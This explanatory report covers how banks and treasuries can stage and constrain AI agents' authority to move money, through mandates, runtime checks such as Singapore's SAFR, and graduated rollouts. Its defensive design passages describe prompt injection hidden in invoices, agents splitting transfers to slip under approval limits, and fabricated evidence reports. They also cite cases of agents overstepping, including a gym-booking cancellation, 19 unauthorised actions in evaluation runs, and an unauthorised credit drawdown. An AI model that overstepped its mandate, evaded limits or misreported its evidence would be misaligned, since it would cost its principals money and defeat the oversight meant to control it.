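# Widening the financial authority of AI agents in banks and corporate treasuries, from pilot to full deployment

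## What it means to give an AI agent authority over money

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose steps and carry them out through software tools. In finance, some of those tools can transfer cash between accounts, place deposits, exchange currency and release payments. Banks and companies have begun to test agents with such tools, mostly in proofs of concept and narrow pilots. An institution that wants to go further has to decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval, and what evidence would justify letting it do more. The treasury is responsible for much of that decision.

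### What a treasury does

A treasury manages an organisation's cash, funding, currency exposure and payments. In a company, it makes sure enough money is in the right account and currency on the day a bill falls due, and tries to earn something on the rest. A bank's treasury does the same for the bank, on a tighter schedule. Customers withdraw deposits and send payments all day, so the bank needs enough money in its central bank account to settle them, a stock of assets it can sell quickly, and access to overnight borrowing. A company that misjudges its cash for a day typically pays overdraft interest or keeps a supplier waiting, whereas a bank that cannot settle its payments alarms other banks and its supervisor within hours.

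An agent could take over part of each of these daily tasks:

- Positioning cash. Staff collect the balance of every account, add the receipts and payments they expect, and work out where there will be too much money or too little.
- Moving money between the organisation's own accounts. Under "zero balancing", for example, each subsidiary's account empties into a central account at the end of the day.
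- Short-term investment. Surplus cash goes into overnight deposits or money market funds, which hold very short-term debt and usually repay investors within a day.
- Currency exchange. A company that sells in dollars and pays wages in euros has to convert one into the other. It may also hedge, which means fixing the rate now for an exchange some months ahead.
- Releasing payments. Someone prepares a payment to a supplier, an employee or a tax office, someone else sends it to the bank, and the money leaves.

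Much of this work is still manual. Miarka (2026) reports in *Tech in corporate treasury* that about one in five large companies still works with spreadsheets and manual processes, and that about 40% of treasury departments run several poorly connected systems for their orders, invoices and ledgers. J.P. Morgan, a US bank that sells treasury services, gives the example of a multinational with 200 bank accounts in 40 countries, where building a live view of total cash is already a large engineering project. Without that view, an agent may base its decisions on outdated balances.

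### Rules, models and agents

People use "automation" to mean three different things, and an example of a cash shortfall shows how they differ. Suppose a manufacturer must pay €4.0 million in wages at noon. At 8 a.m., its payroll account holds €3.1 million. A customer has promised to pay €1.5 million into that account by 11 a.m. but has paid late before. The manufacturer also has €6 million in a money market fund, which takes same-day orders until 11 a.m., and an unused credit line.

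A fixed rule carries out the same instruction whenever its condition holds. The manufacturer's rule tops up the payroll account every evening if the balance has fallen below €500,000. At eight in the morning the balance is far above that, so nothing happens. If the customer pays late, the account runs €900,000 short at noon, and the rule doesn't top it up until the evening. The company could write a better rule that counts the wages due that day, but somebody has to foresee each such case.

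A forecasting model estimates from the customer's payment history that the money will probably arrive after noon, and recommends taking €1 million out of the fund. No money moves until the treasurer reads the recommendation, agrees and enters the order. If she is in a meeting until half past eleven, she will be too late to act on the forecast, even though it was right.

An agent has access to the balances, the forecast and the order system. It compares the fund's deadline with the customer's payment record, and at 8:05 it orders a €1 million withdrawal from the fund. If the customer pays on time, the agent reinvests the surplus. If the fund is closed for a holiday, it looks for another source, such as spare cash in a subsidiary's account. Nobody specified these steps in advance. This freedom makes the agent useful when something unusual happens, but also risky, because it might just as easily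 have drawn on the credit line, leading to fees and questions from lenders.

*Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash*, from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes products that move surplus cash into funds, overnight deposits or internal pools, then move it back when it is needed for payroll or suppliers' bills. Sellers use the word "agentic" loosely, though, so a buyer should ask which steps the software decides for itself and which it can execute.

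An agent is often the wrong choice. In Cole, Stohr and colleagues' *GenAI in Treasury* (2025), a guide from the bank Citi and the consultancy Zanders, a treasury director at Unilever says that his company automates rule-based processes and applies AI where decisions need judgment and pattern recognition. The guide's checklist also advises against using generative AI, for now, in processes that cannot tolerate errors or oversight. A nightly sweep between two accounts needs no judgment, so a rule can do it more cheaply and in the same way every time.

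### The mandate and the controls around it

A mandate is the written authority that specifies which financial actions an agent may take, for whom, up to what limits and under whose responsibility. The manufacturer's mandate might allow transfers of up to €2 million a day between its own euro accounts and one named fund, with the group treasurer answerable for the results. This mandate does not cover the credit line, so the agent may not use it, even when doing so looks sensible. The agent has to escalate, which means sending the proposed action to a person to decide.

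Companies already limit people in this way. The board delegates authority to the chief financial officer (CFO), who delegates some of it to the treasurer, who lets a dealer trade up to a set amount. Nobody can delegate more authority than they have. An agent's mandate is at the end of that chain, so if the treasurer may invest up to €10 million, no agent working under her authority may invest more.

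Segregation of duties is the rule that whoever prepares a payment may not also approve it. An employee who can do both can steal, or make a mistake that nobody catches. An agent that reads an invoice, sets up the payee and releases the money breaks the same rule. Splitting the work between two agents only partly solves the problem, because if both run on the same model and read the same forged invoice, they may both accept it. J.P. Morgan expects fraudsters to target the documents and records that agents rely on, using synthetic invoices and altered payee records.

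A person assigned to approve an agent's decisions may not check them properly, a weakness that the same J.P. Morgan essay illustrates, partly by accident. In its imagined scene, an agent finds that a supplier has changed its invoicing currency, which would leave a $2.3 million mismatch over the quarter. The agent prices a hedge against three quotes, and the treasurer approves it in nine seconds because it falls within bands the company authorised in advance. The CFO holds back on a recommendation to draw on a credit facility, which lies outside those bands, because the assumptions behind it look stale. Nine seconds is hardly long enough to check a hedge. The essay also warns that staff who face a flood of escalations may start to approve them without looking, which would remove the second check that human approval is meant to provide.

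Banks and many large companies divide risk management into three lines. The treasury that uses the agent takes the risk and is responsible for the results. An independent risk function challenges the limits and tests whether the agent performs as intended. Internal audit examines whether the treasury and the risk function did their jobs. The board sets the risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it has said it will accept, and the agent's authority must stay within it however well the agent performs in tests. For example, a board might accept losing some interest on a poor investment but not accept any payment to an unverified payee.

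Responsibility for a bad transfer is less settled. J.P. Morgan proposes dividing it into layers. The builder answers for what the system can do, the risk function for the constraints, and a senior manager for the governance that connects them, while the agent "is accountable to its audit log". But an audit log is only a record, and an agent cannot lose its job or repay a loss, so the mandate has to name a person who is responsible.

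### Why authority widens in stages

A stage is a period with stated entry and exit conditions, during which the agent has one fixed mandate. The first reason to work in stages is that errors differ greatly from one task to the next.

| Task | A plausible error | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning cash | The agent counts a receipt twice | Correct the figure, if nobody has acted on it |
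| Moving money between own accounts | It empties an account that needed the cash | Send the money back and pay any overdraft interest |
| Short-term investment | It ties up Friday's payroll for a month | Break the deposit at a penalty, or borrow |
| Currency exchange | It sells dollars when it should buy them | Trade the other way and bear any loss |
| Releasing payments | It pays a fraudster | Ask the receiving bank for the money, often in vain |

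At an interest rate of 3%, an agent that invests €10 million that would otherwise have sat idle earns about €820 a night. A single irrecoverable payment of €1 million wipes out more than three years of these earnings. Faster payments leave less time to catch such a mistake. Miarka notes that banks in the euro area must now be able to send and receive instant payments, which reach the payee within seconds.

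Success at one task is also weak evidence that an agent will succeed at another. An agent that forecasts cash well from past flows may still miss a forged invoice when releasing payments. Even on the same task, performance can decline when conditions change. J.P. Morgan warns that a model trained on three years of stable interest rates will perform badly when rates jump, and that a model tuned to match records in one accounting system can produce false matches after the company moves to another. These warnings rest on experience and reasoning rather than measurements, but they match what forecasters would expect. A clean record is therefore a reason to trust an agent only with the same task under similar conditions.

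Caution also costs money, because idle cash earns nothing. PYMNTS argues that higher interest rates, growing numbers of accounts and better forecasts have together made automated cash management worthwhile. That argument is strongest for short-term investment and transfers between an organisation's own accounts, where most errors cost little, and weak for payments to outsiders. *The Agentic Enterprise Connects AI to Real Business Results* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an e-book in which executives from Visa, FIS and other payments firms take a similar position, that companies may delegate low-risk, structured tasks first and keep stronger controls where money, fraud or credit is at stake. These executives are selling to nervous buyers, so their agreement is weak evidence that a staged rollout works, but it does suggest that few vendors expect customers to skip it.

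### How far adoption has gone

PYMNTS's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) reports that 32% of CFOs were very or extremely interested in treasury agents, and that 47% would grant them no access. PYMNTS repeated both figures in late 2026, in an article about a trial at the bank BNY, but they date from July 2025 and come from its survey of 60 CFOs of US companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Interest in agents for financial planning was higher, at 70%. "Access" covered both viewing internal directories, such as lists of vendors, and permission to act, for instance by initiating a payment. Another 45% of the CFOs would grant limited access and 8% moderate access, which PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025) describes as carrying out tasks with human approval. None would grant more. The sample is small, and only seven of the 60 companies were using or piloting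 agents at all, so the "43% of active adopters" who would grant moderate access were three people.

Newer surveys from the same publisher show that companies use much more AI but have given it little more authority. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Time to Cash*, based on a survey of 100 US CFOs, found that 94% of companies used at least one AI tool for cash flow, up from 70% in 2025. J.P. Morgan, which sells cash management to such companies, collaborated on that report, according to PYMNTS's *Study Finds CFOs Find AI Can't Clear Every Cash Flow Bottleneck* (2026). Later that month, PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) found that 80% of finance teams used generative AI for cash flow management, up from 16% a year earlier, while 5% used agentic AI for it, down from 6% in 2025.

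Agents have spread much further outside the treasury. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported from its own study that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI somewhere. Yet 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and 20% would let them complete tasks, either with approval or alone. Compared with the 8% from July 2025, the 20% may reflect growing trust, but the answer options differ and the earlier sample was tiny.

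Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a research firm that sells benchmarking data to the financial industry, has published two studies of AI in corporate treasuries. The first, in 2025, covered more than 100 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Bloomberg Law, 2026). About half had deployed some AI in treasury, but fewer than one in ten had built it into daily work such as forecasting or fraud detection (Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 2026). The second surveyed treasury professionals at 142 large companies in February 2026. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Treasury tech tools* (2026) reports that more than half use AI for account reconciliation or expect to within 12 months. The equivalent share is almost half for cash forecasting and more than a third for payment and exception management. Because these figures combine current use with plans, they don't show how many companies were already using AI. The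 question also covered AI in general, so a tool that flags a suspicious payment would count.

In a survey by Citi and the industry body NeuGroup, published in October 2025, Cole and colleagues asked 75 treasury professionals about generative AI. Only 3% said they had deployed it successfully, while 82% were still identifying or exploring uses. Asked what held them back, 59% named limited resources in the treasury team, 45% named data problems, and 8% named objections from compliance or governance. The last figure may be low because few of these teams had yet built anything for a compliance department to object to.

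*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people across industries in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The function need not be finance, and across all respondents IT had the highest share of any single function, at 12%. The survey also found that 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some effect on earnings before interest and taxes, almost the same share as in 2025. That figure covers organisations of every size and AI of every kind, so it cannot show whether agents raise earnings at the large firms that are scaling them.

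The most optimistic survey comes from OvationCXM (2026), which sells agent connections and software that links banks with their customers' systems. A panel provider questioned 522 US finance professionals for the company in April 2026, and 72% said they would let agentic AI act in their banking workflows "if it were secure and compliant". OvationCXM defined agentic AI as systems that initiate and complete multi-step financial tasks within set limits and approvals, which is close to the kind of agent discussed here. But the question assumes the security and compliance that a treasurer would need to establish, so the 72% are best read as people who would say yes once somebody else had established both.

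## Writing the mandate and enforcing its limits

Somebody has to write down what an agent may do before anyone can establish that the agent is secure and compliant. For example, a hypothetical company holds €200 million in 12 bank accounts, and its treasury staff make 40 transfers between those accounts each working day. Thirty of the transfers are under €250,000 and average €60,000, for a total of about €1.8 million a day. The company wants an agent to make these 30 transfers and its staff to keep making the ten larger ones.

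### What a mandate has to fix

Institutions have no common form for a mandate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking body MLCommons, says that no published standard specifies how to state an agent's permissions in a way that others can test. It proposes four headings: how much the agent does on its own, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

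| Term | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | An agent meant to move cash also draws on a credit line, because its tools allow it |
| Accounts, currencies and instruments | It empties the account that holds money for taxes, or buys a fund the board never approved |
| Approved counterparties | It sends money to an account number from a forged letter |
| Amount per action | A lost decimal point turns €60,000.00 into €6 million |
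| Total per day | Many small transfers move more than one large transfer could |
| Actions per hour | A software fault repeats one transfer hundreds of times before anyone notices |
| Minimum balances | An account runs dry the day before a large payment falls due |
| Hours | Money moves at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody is there to stop it |
| Expiry date | A mandate for a three-month trial is still in force two years later |
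| Named owner | After a bad transfer, treasury, IT and the software vendor all blame one another |

A limit on the amount per action gives little protection on its own. If the example company's only limit were €250,000 per transfer, an agent making one such transfer every minute could move €120 million in an eight-hour day, or 60% of the company's cash. With a further limit of ten transfers an hour, it could still move €20 million a day, about 11 times the usual value of the 30 small transfers. A limit on the daily total would bring this down to a sensible amount.

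An agent can also get around a limit by splitting a transfer. If transfers above €250,000 need a person's approval, an agent can move €400,000 without it by making two transfers of €200,000. It may do this without intending to evade the limit, simply because it finds that smaller transfers go through. Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI* describes how controls on individual steps miss risks that arise only from the whole sequence. The mandate therefore has to define which transfers count together toward the limit.

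When several agents share one mandate, they can together exceed the authorised daily total while each stays within its own limit. TFSF Ventures (2026), a firm that sells agent software, warns of this in a press release. A shared total can also fail if two proposals arrive at once. Suppose the limit is €2.5 million, the agents have used €2.3 million, and two of them each propose to move €150,000. Either transfer would fit, but both together would take the total to €2.6 million. If the software checks the second before recording the first, both pass. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) proposes a control system for agents in financial markets that avoids this by reserving room under the limit before it gives final authorisation. After the transaction, the system compares the reservation with what happened and updates the authority that remains.

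An expiry date is not enough if the agent changes before then. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent's risk shifts when its vendor updates the model or when it gains new tools or login credentials, sometimes without any explicit decision by the institution. They would tie every claim about an agent to one exact configuration and let a material change void or narrow the claim. A mandate can likewise name the model version and the tools, and lapse when they change.

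### Why the limits belong outside the model

The easiest way to impose a mandate is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example by telling it never to transfer more than €250,000 and to use only 12 specified accounts. The agent will probably comply most of the time. But a model receives its instructions as text, just as it does invoices and emails, so an outsider can hide a line in an invoice telling the agent that a new account has been approved. This attack is called prompt injection. Even without an attacker, a model may interpret the same instruction differently in different contexts. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, argue that telling a model to follow a policy cannot make the policy impossible to bypass when the same software also controls the route to the payment system.

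A runtime check is a control outside the model that tests each proposed action against the mandate before it is carried out. In the design Gong and colleagues describe, the agent has no standing authority to pay. It submits a proposal with the exact amount, accounts and purpose. A separate program that uses fixed rules and no AI model compares the proposal with the mandate, the current state of the limits and any approvals. If the proposal passes, the program issues a signed permission that covers only that proposal, works once and soon expires. The payment system verifies the permission before it moves the money. If the agent changes the recipient after the check, the permission no longer matches and the payment system refuses the transfer.

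To test this design, Gong and colleagues simulated 36 attacks, trying nine kinds in each of four areas of finance. The attacks included excessive amounts, swapped recipients, expired mandates and prompt injection. The first version gave the agent direct access to the payment step and let all 36 through. The second ran common checks inside the software that operates the agent and let 20 through. The version with the separate check stopped all 36. All three versions carried out the eight legitimate actions. No live AI model took part, and the researchers acknowledge that a mandatory mechanism should score perfectly on the attacks it exists to stop. The second version's 20 failures are more instructive than that perfect score, because they occurred despite its checks, which did not tie permission to one exact transfer or prevent the agent from using that permission again.

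Human approval can fail for the same reason. If a treasurer approves a €400,000 transfer to the payroll account and the agent can then change the destination, her approval does not control where the money goes. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that CFOs are moving approval outside the AI and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

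An agent can break a written rule that no software enforces. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not restrict who could cancel a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, and could not undo it. The commentary also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs of agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These runs show that agents built on leading models sometimes overstep, but because they were stress tests, they cannot show how often a treasury agent would.

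Hsu and colleagues propose using software to make forbidden actions on shared agent platforms impossible, instead of prohibiting them by policy. One way to do this is to keep bank credentials away from the agent, because an agent that can log in to the bank can bypass any check. Telling the agent its limits is still useful because it will make fewer proposals that the check has to reject, but the company's safety should not depend on those instructions.

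### How SAFR checks a proposed action

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for a runtime check called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped write it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. Several of them earn money from payments, so they have a commercial interest in making payments by agents acceptable. SAFR is an industry reference model that institutions can adapt. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. A bank that builds everything in SAFR has therefore not satisfied any regulator by doing so.

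Every check starts with a record that SAFR calls the governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the envelope sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. For a transfer, that means the amount, the two accounts, the reason for moving the money, and the balances and forecasts that support it. Four components then handle the envelope.

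The software first matches the proposal to a registered agent. Without this step, one program could use another's limits, or a developer's test script could pass for the live agent.

The controls repository holds the institution's rules, drawn from company policy, regulation, product terms and the mandate itself. Boksic (2026) distinguishes two kinds of control in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a post that quotes the white paper closely and promotes his company's software for monitoring traffic between programs. Generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, give a definite yes or no. Controls specific to AI, such as a test of whether the evidence is good enough, often give only a probability, which brings some uncertainty back into the check. A cautious institution can let these AI-specific controls stop a transfer or send it to a person, without ever letting them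 override a fixed limit.

Next, the disposition engine compares the proposal with these rules and selects one of four outcomes:

- Carry out, which SAFR calls "auto-execute". The transfer goes ahead.
- Deny. The transfer doesn't happen.
- Escalate. The transfer waits for a person to decide.
- Allow but flag, which SAFR calls "observe". The transfer goes ahead, and the software marks it for attention.

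According to Boksic, the choice depends on five factors: whether the institution can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is under regulation, and how unusual it is. The institution can judge the last factor only if it has a record of normal behaviour. He also reports that the white paper criticises current escalation practice, in which a person gets "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline or audit record. A mandate should therefore name who receives an escalation and what happens if that person doesn't reply.

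The audit log is append-only, so users can add entries but cannot change or delete earlier ones without leaving evidence. Each entry includes the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and how long each step took. An auditor can use the log to find out why a transfer went ahead, even if the limits have since changed.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install these controls. With native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. A gateway is a separate program that intercepts the calls an existing agent sends to other systems. Native integration supplies the agent's reasons and evidence, but a company has to build it into each agent, and the record is accurate only if the agent reports accurately. A gateway suits software the company has bought and cannot modify. It captures the actual instruction, though often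 without the reasoning behind it. Either arrangement fails if the agent has another route to the bank, so the payment system should reject any instruction that has not passed the check.

When a company's agent uses a bank account, both the company and the bank need controls. On 19 November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol and a sandbox, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. A bank could use the protocol, which MAS intends to help develop, to establish the identity, authority and mandate of a customer's agent. The sandbox will be a controlled environment for trials in which agents handle corporate treasury and payments. The company would set the mandate, while the bank would set its own controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction. Chia also advised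 people against giving personal agents the login details for their financial accounts, as some already do. Gan Kim Yong, who chairs MAS, said a day earlier that institutions and companies remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*.

### The example company's first mandate

The example company writes the following mandate, the first that lets its agent move money without a person's approval.

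1. Owner. The group treasurer is responsible for everything the agent does under this mandate.
2. Agent. The mandate covers one registered agent, with the model version, instructions and tools that the risk function has tested. It lapses if any of them changes.
3. Permitted actions. The agent may transfer euros between the company's 12 listed accounts by ordinary bank transfer. It may not pay anyone else, invest, borrow, exchange currency or change the list of accounts.
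4. Counterparties. The only approved counterparties are the banks that hold the 12 accounts.
5. Amount per transfer. The limit is €250,000. Transfers from one account to the same other account on one day count as a single transfer.
6. Total per day. The limit is €2.5 million.
7. Transfers per hour. The limit is ten. If the agent tries to exceed it, the check suspends the agent until the treasurer restarts it.
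8. Minimum balances. After each transfer, the paying account must still hold enough for all payments due within two working days, plus €500,000.
9. Hours. The agent may act from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on working days.
10. Expiry. The mandate ends 90 days after the chief financial officer signs it.
11. Denial. The check denies any proposal that falls outside clauses 2, 3, 4, 9 or 10, and any proposal for which it cannot confirm the balances.
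12. Escalation. The check sends any proposal that exceeds a limit in clauses 5, 6 or 8 to the treasury manager on duty, who may approve it within her own authority. If she has not decided within 30 minutes, the proposal lapses.
13. Flagging. The check carries out but flags any transfer above €100,000 between two accounts that have not exchanged money in the past 60 working days. An analyst reviews it by the end of the next working day.
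14. Changes to the check. The treasurer requests any change to the limits or the list of accounts, and the risk function enters it. Neither can do both.

The daily limit is about 40% above the usual €1.8 million, which leaves room for a busy day. Clause 14 matters as much as the limits, because anyone who can add an account to the list on their own can make a fraudulent transfer look legitimate. Before the mandate takes effect, the company should also deliberately submit some forbidden transfers to check that the controls work. Hsu and colleagues would treat a claim about an agent's controls as false if a control appears in the documents but is missing from the running system.

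One day's proposals show how the check works. At 9.20 a.m., the agent proposes to move €60,000 from the account that collects customers' payments to the one that pays suppliers. Both accounts are on the list, and the amount is well within the limits. The collection account holds €2.1 million and has €900,000 of payments due within two working days, so clause 8 requires it to keep €1.4 million. The transfer would leave €2.04 million, so the check carries it out.

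At 10.05, the agent proposes to send €180,000 to an account that isn't on the list, because it has read an email saying that a subsidiary has changed banks. The amount is within the limit and the email may be genuine, but clause 3 allows no other accounts, so the check denies the transfer. If the subsidiary has changed banks, the treasurer can confirm this by phone and ask the risk function to update the list.

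At 11.30, the agent proposes to move €400,000 from the collection account to the payroll account for the next day's wages. The amount exceeds the limit in clause 5, so the check escalates the transfer to the treasury manager, who compares the amount with the wage file and approves that exact transfer. Splitting it into two transfers of €200,000 would not have avoided her review, because the second would have brought the day's total between those accounts to €400,000.

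At 3.40 p.m., the agent proposes to move €240,000 between the accounts of two subsidiaries that have not exchanged money for 60 working days. The transfer is within every limit but meets the condition in clause 13, so the check carries it out and flags it. The next morning, the analyst finds that one subsidiary had an unusually large tax bill. Reviewing a transfer after the money has moved is tolerable between the company's own accounts, where the analyst could have sent it back, but it would be a poor way to handle a payment to an outside party.

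### What a runtime check cannot catch

A runtime check tests whether the agent may do something, not whether it should. Suppose the account that supplied the €240,000 had a large supplier payment due in three working days. Clause 8 covers only two working days, so the check would have allowed the transfer even if it left the account short for that payment. The agent could also run up bank fees by moving money between accounts for no purpose, without breaking any clause. Hsu and colleagues make the same distinction about the agent platforms that banks build for their staff, noting that proof that a platform contains its agents does not show whether any agent's work is good.

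The check also cannot catch an agent that fails to act. If the agent does not top up the payroll account, there is no proposal to test, and the wages go unpaid even though the agent has breached no limit.

False data is harder to deal with, because it can mislead both the agent and the check. If someone forgets to upload the wage file, both work from an incomplete list of payments, and the check approves a transfer that drains the payroll account. Getting balances from the bank instead of from the agent's report removes one source of error. Boksic says the SAFR paper warns of an attack in which the agent's declared evidence is fabricated but internally consistent. He recommends comparing that evidence with an independent record of the agent's activity. His company sells such records, but the advice is reasonable. The comparison would expose an agent that falsely claims to have checked a balance,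 though it would not reveal that the balance was wrong at the source.

Gong and colleagues sort the objects of control into those that software can enforce, those that it can only record because someone vouches for them, and those that remain a matter of human judgment. The €250,000 limit is in the first group. A manager's statement that she has checked the wage file is in the second, since software can verify her signature but not whether she checked the file carefully. Whether €250,000 was a sensible limit is in the third, since software would enforce the limit even if the treasurer had set it ten times too high.

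The mandate can limit the cost of mistakes that pass the check. If the example company's agent sent a whole day's €2.5 million to the wrong accounts, and the company had to borrow that amount overnight at 8%, the interest would be about €550. The money would still belong to the company, because the agent cannot pay outsiders. Unpaid wages would do more damage, and no limit on transfers prevents them. The company therefore needs an alarm, separate from the agent, that alerts a person when an account holds too little for the next day's payments.

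## Dividing the expansion into stages

The example company's first mandate lets its agent make 30 transfers a day that nobody approves beforehand. The company should not start with that much authority, because the runtime check cannot show whether the agent chooses sensible transfers within its limits. The company can test this in six stages, and the agent's choices affect real money only from the third stage onward.

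### What changes at each stage

The first stage is replay, in which the company runs the agent on past data, such as last year's balances and payments, and compares its choices with what staff did and what happened afterwards. The agent has no connection to any bank. The company can work through a year of data in a few days and repeat the hardest days as often as it likes. But the historical data doesn't reflect the effects of the agent's choices. If the agent would have moved €1 million on a Monday, Tuesday's historical balances no longer apply, and the company has to estimate what would have followed.

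In shadow running, the agent makes decisions using live data, but they have no effect and staff still make the transfers. The company learns how the agent handles late balances and missing files, problems that staff have often already corrected in historical records. PYMNTS reports that before trusting treasury agents, companies test them alongside manual processes.

Next, the agent prepares real transfers and a person releases each one. Staff can now measure the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that they change or reject.

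Execution within tight limits is the biggest step, because the runtime check replaces the human reviewer. In earlier stages, a bad transfer goes through only if both the agent and the reviewer fail, but at this stage a mistake by the agent is enough if the transfer is within the limits. People review the transfers that the check escalates before they go through, and the rest afterwards.

Execution within wider limits keeps this arrangement but allows larger amounts or additional actions. Under routine authority, the limits don't change, but staff no longer review every ordinary transaction. They handle escalations, flagged transfers and alarms, and check a sample of the rest.

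### Where published ladders disagree

Other ladders measure different things. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, rank systems by how much they decide for themselves. The two economists, from the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, describe five levels:

- Tool. The system raises alerts under fixed rules and answers questions about balances, and a cash manager makes every decision.
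- Assistant. It recommends an action, such as a transfer of liquidity, and the cash manager carries it out.
- Operator. It carries out predefined workflows, such as routing non-urgent payments, without a person starting them.
- Actor. It changes payment priorities and strategy as conditions change, within risk limits that the cash manager sets.
- Agent. It runs the whole process and implements its decisions with minimal oversight.

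The scale ignores the amount of money involved. An operator that routes €500 million under fixed rules ranks below an actor that can reprioritise €5,000, although the operator could do far more damage. A bank also could not use the scale to distinguish replay, shadow running and release by a person, because all three would count as assistant-level work. The economists' own experiments, which involved no real money, were also mainly at that level. In a summary for SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, Aldasoro and Desai recommend staged deployment that starts with low-risk work such as queues of non-urgent payments, but they set no conditions there for moving up.

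The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026 and revised in May, uses two scales. One covers what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do, and the other covers how freely it decides, which depends partly on human involvement. That involvement ranges from a person approving every action to the agent needing no approval, though people may audit its actions later. Between these extremes, a person approves either all significant steps, such as any payment, or only critical ones, such as payments above a set amount.

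IMDA recommends controlling which users, tools and systems come first in a rollout. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did this with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave them to its own developers for use on low-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend them to other agencies.

IMDA is less consistent about payments. It gives them as an example of irreversible actions that need a person's approval, but one of its levels allows smaller payments without that approval. A treasury can resolve this by treating transfers between its own accounts separately from payments to outsiders.

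The consultancy EY divides the expansion by time, in an 18-month roadmap that starts with one pilot, in cash forecasting or reconciliation, and ends with a central team that runs agents for the whole treasury. EY's *From spreadsheet heroics to autonomous treasury* advises that the agent should recommend and a person approve, with no autonomous payments during the pilot. At scale, agents and automated workflows would handle about 80% of routine coordination and processing. A treasurer can't use that figure to decide when an agent may release a payment. The figure also isn't backed by a published trial; EY (2026) attributes the findings to its Indian firm's work with treasuries.

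*Agentic Finance* (Callway and Grevy, 2026), a guide published by the treasury software company Kyriba, assigns authority by type of work, using four operating modes. In Mode 1, people work without AI. In Mode 2, the agent drafts or recommends and a person approves. In Mode 3, the agent runs the workflow while people supervise through exception queues and periodic checks. In Mode 4, the agent works from end to end, and people handle only escalated exceptions and occasional quality reviews. The choice of mode depends on how often a decision recurs, how much is at stake, how stable the process is and how sensitive it is from a regulatory standpoint. Some work, such as negotiating a new credit facility, may therefore never leave Mode 1.

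Callway and Grevy warn against moving a workflow to Mode 4 before it has succeeded in Mode 3. But they illustrate their definitions of these modes with fraud detection, reconciliation and netting calculations, none of which moves money. A company that lets an agent execute transfers is already going beyond these examples. EY and Kyriba also benefit from advising caution, because EY sells the preparatory work and Kyriba sells software with the recommended controls.

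Some proposals stop short of full autonomy. Payment Expert (2026) reports on an International Monetary Fund paper that would limit agents to an "intent and orchestration" layer, where they interpret what users want and coordinate transactions. Execution would remain separate, because payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability. This conflicts with the top level of Aldasoro and Desai's scale, where the agent implements its own decisions. It fits more easily with the example company's runtime check, because widening the agent's authority only changes the limits in a program outside the model.

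### Widening one dimension at a time

An agent's authority has at least five dimensions: the type of action, the amount, the counterparty, how far the company can reverse the action, and how closely people supervise it. A good record on one dimension is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on the others, just as a good record on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on other tasks.

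Callway and Grevy illustrate this with a composite case based on conversations with treasury teams. Over six weeks, an agent recommends 23 transfers between a group's companies, and staff approve them all with a single click. One night at quarter-end, the agent finds a possible $14 million shortfall, makes three transfers and draws on a credit facility before anyone arrives at work. The drawdown triggers a duty to report to lenders. The written policy covered transfers but not borrowing, and the agent had treated the two as similar. A legal review takes three weeks and finds no material harm, but the company suspends the programme. The case shows why 23 good transfers are no evidence that an agent should be able to borrow, although a composite cannot show how often such incidents happen.

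Widening one dimension at a time also makes failures easier to trace. Suppose the example company raises its transfer limit, adds a bank and ends its daily reviews on the same day, and a month later an account runs short. The agent may be misjudging larger amounts or misreading the new bank's balances. It may also have been making this mistake all along, with reviewers catching it until the daily reviews ended. If the company had changed only the transfer limit, that change would be the obvious likely cause, and the company could restore the old limit while it investigated. This comparison works only if the agent stays the same, which is one reason the mandate specifies the model version. Even then, the cause may be something else that happened at the same time, such as a quarter-end.

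IMDA's advice on managing changes supports this caution. IMDA classes a change in an agent's autonomy, like a new model, as a material change that may require a full review.

### What the company can get back

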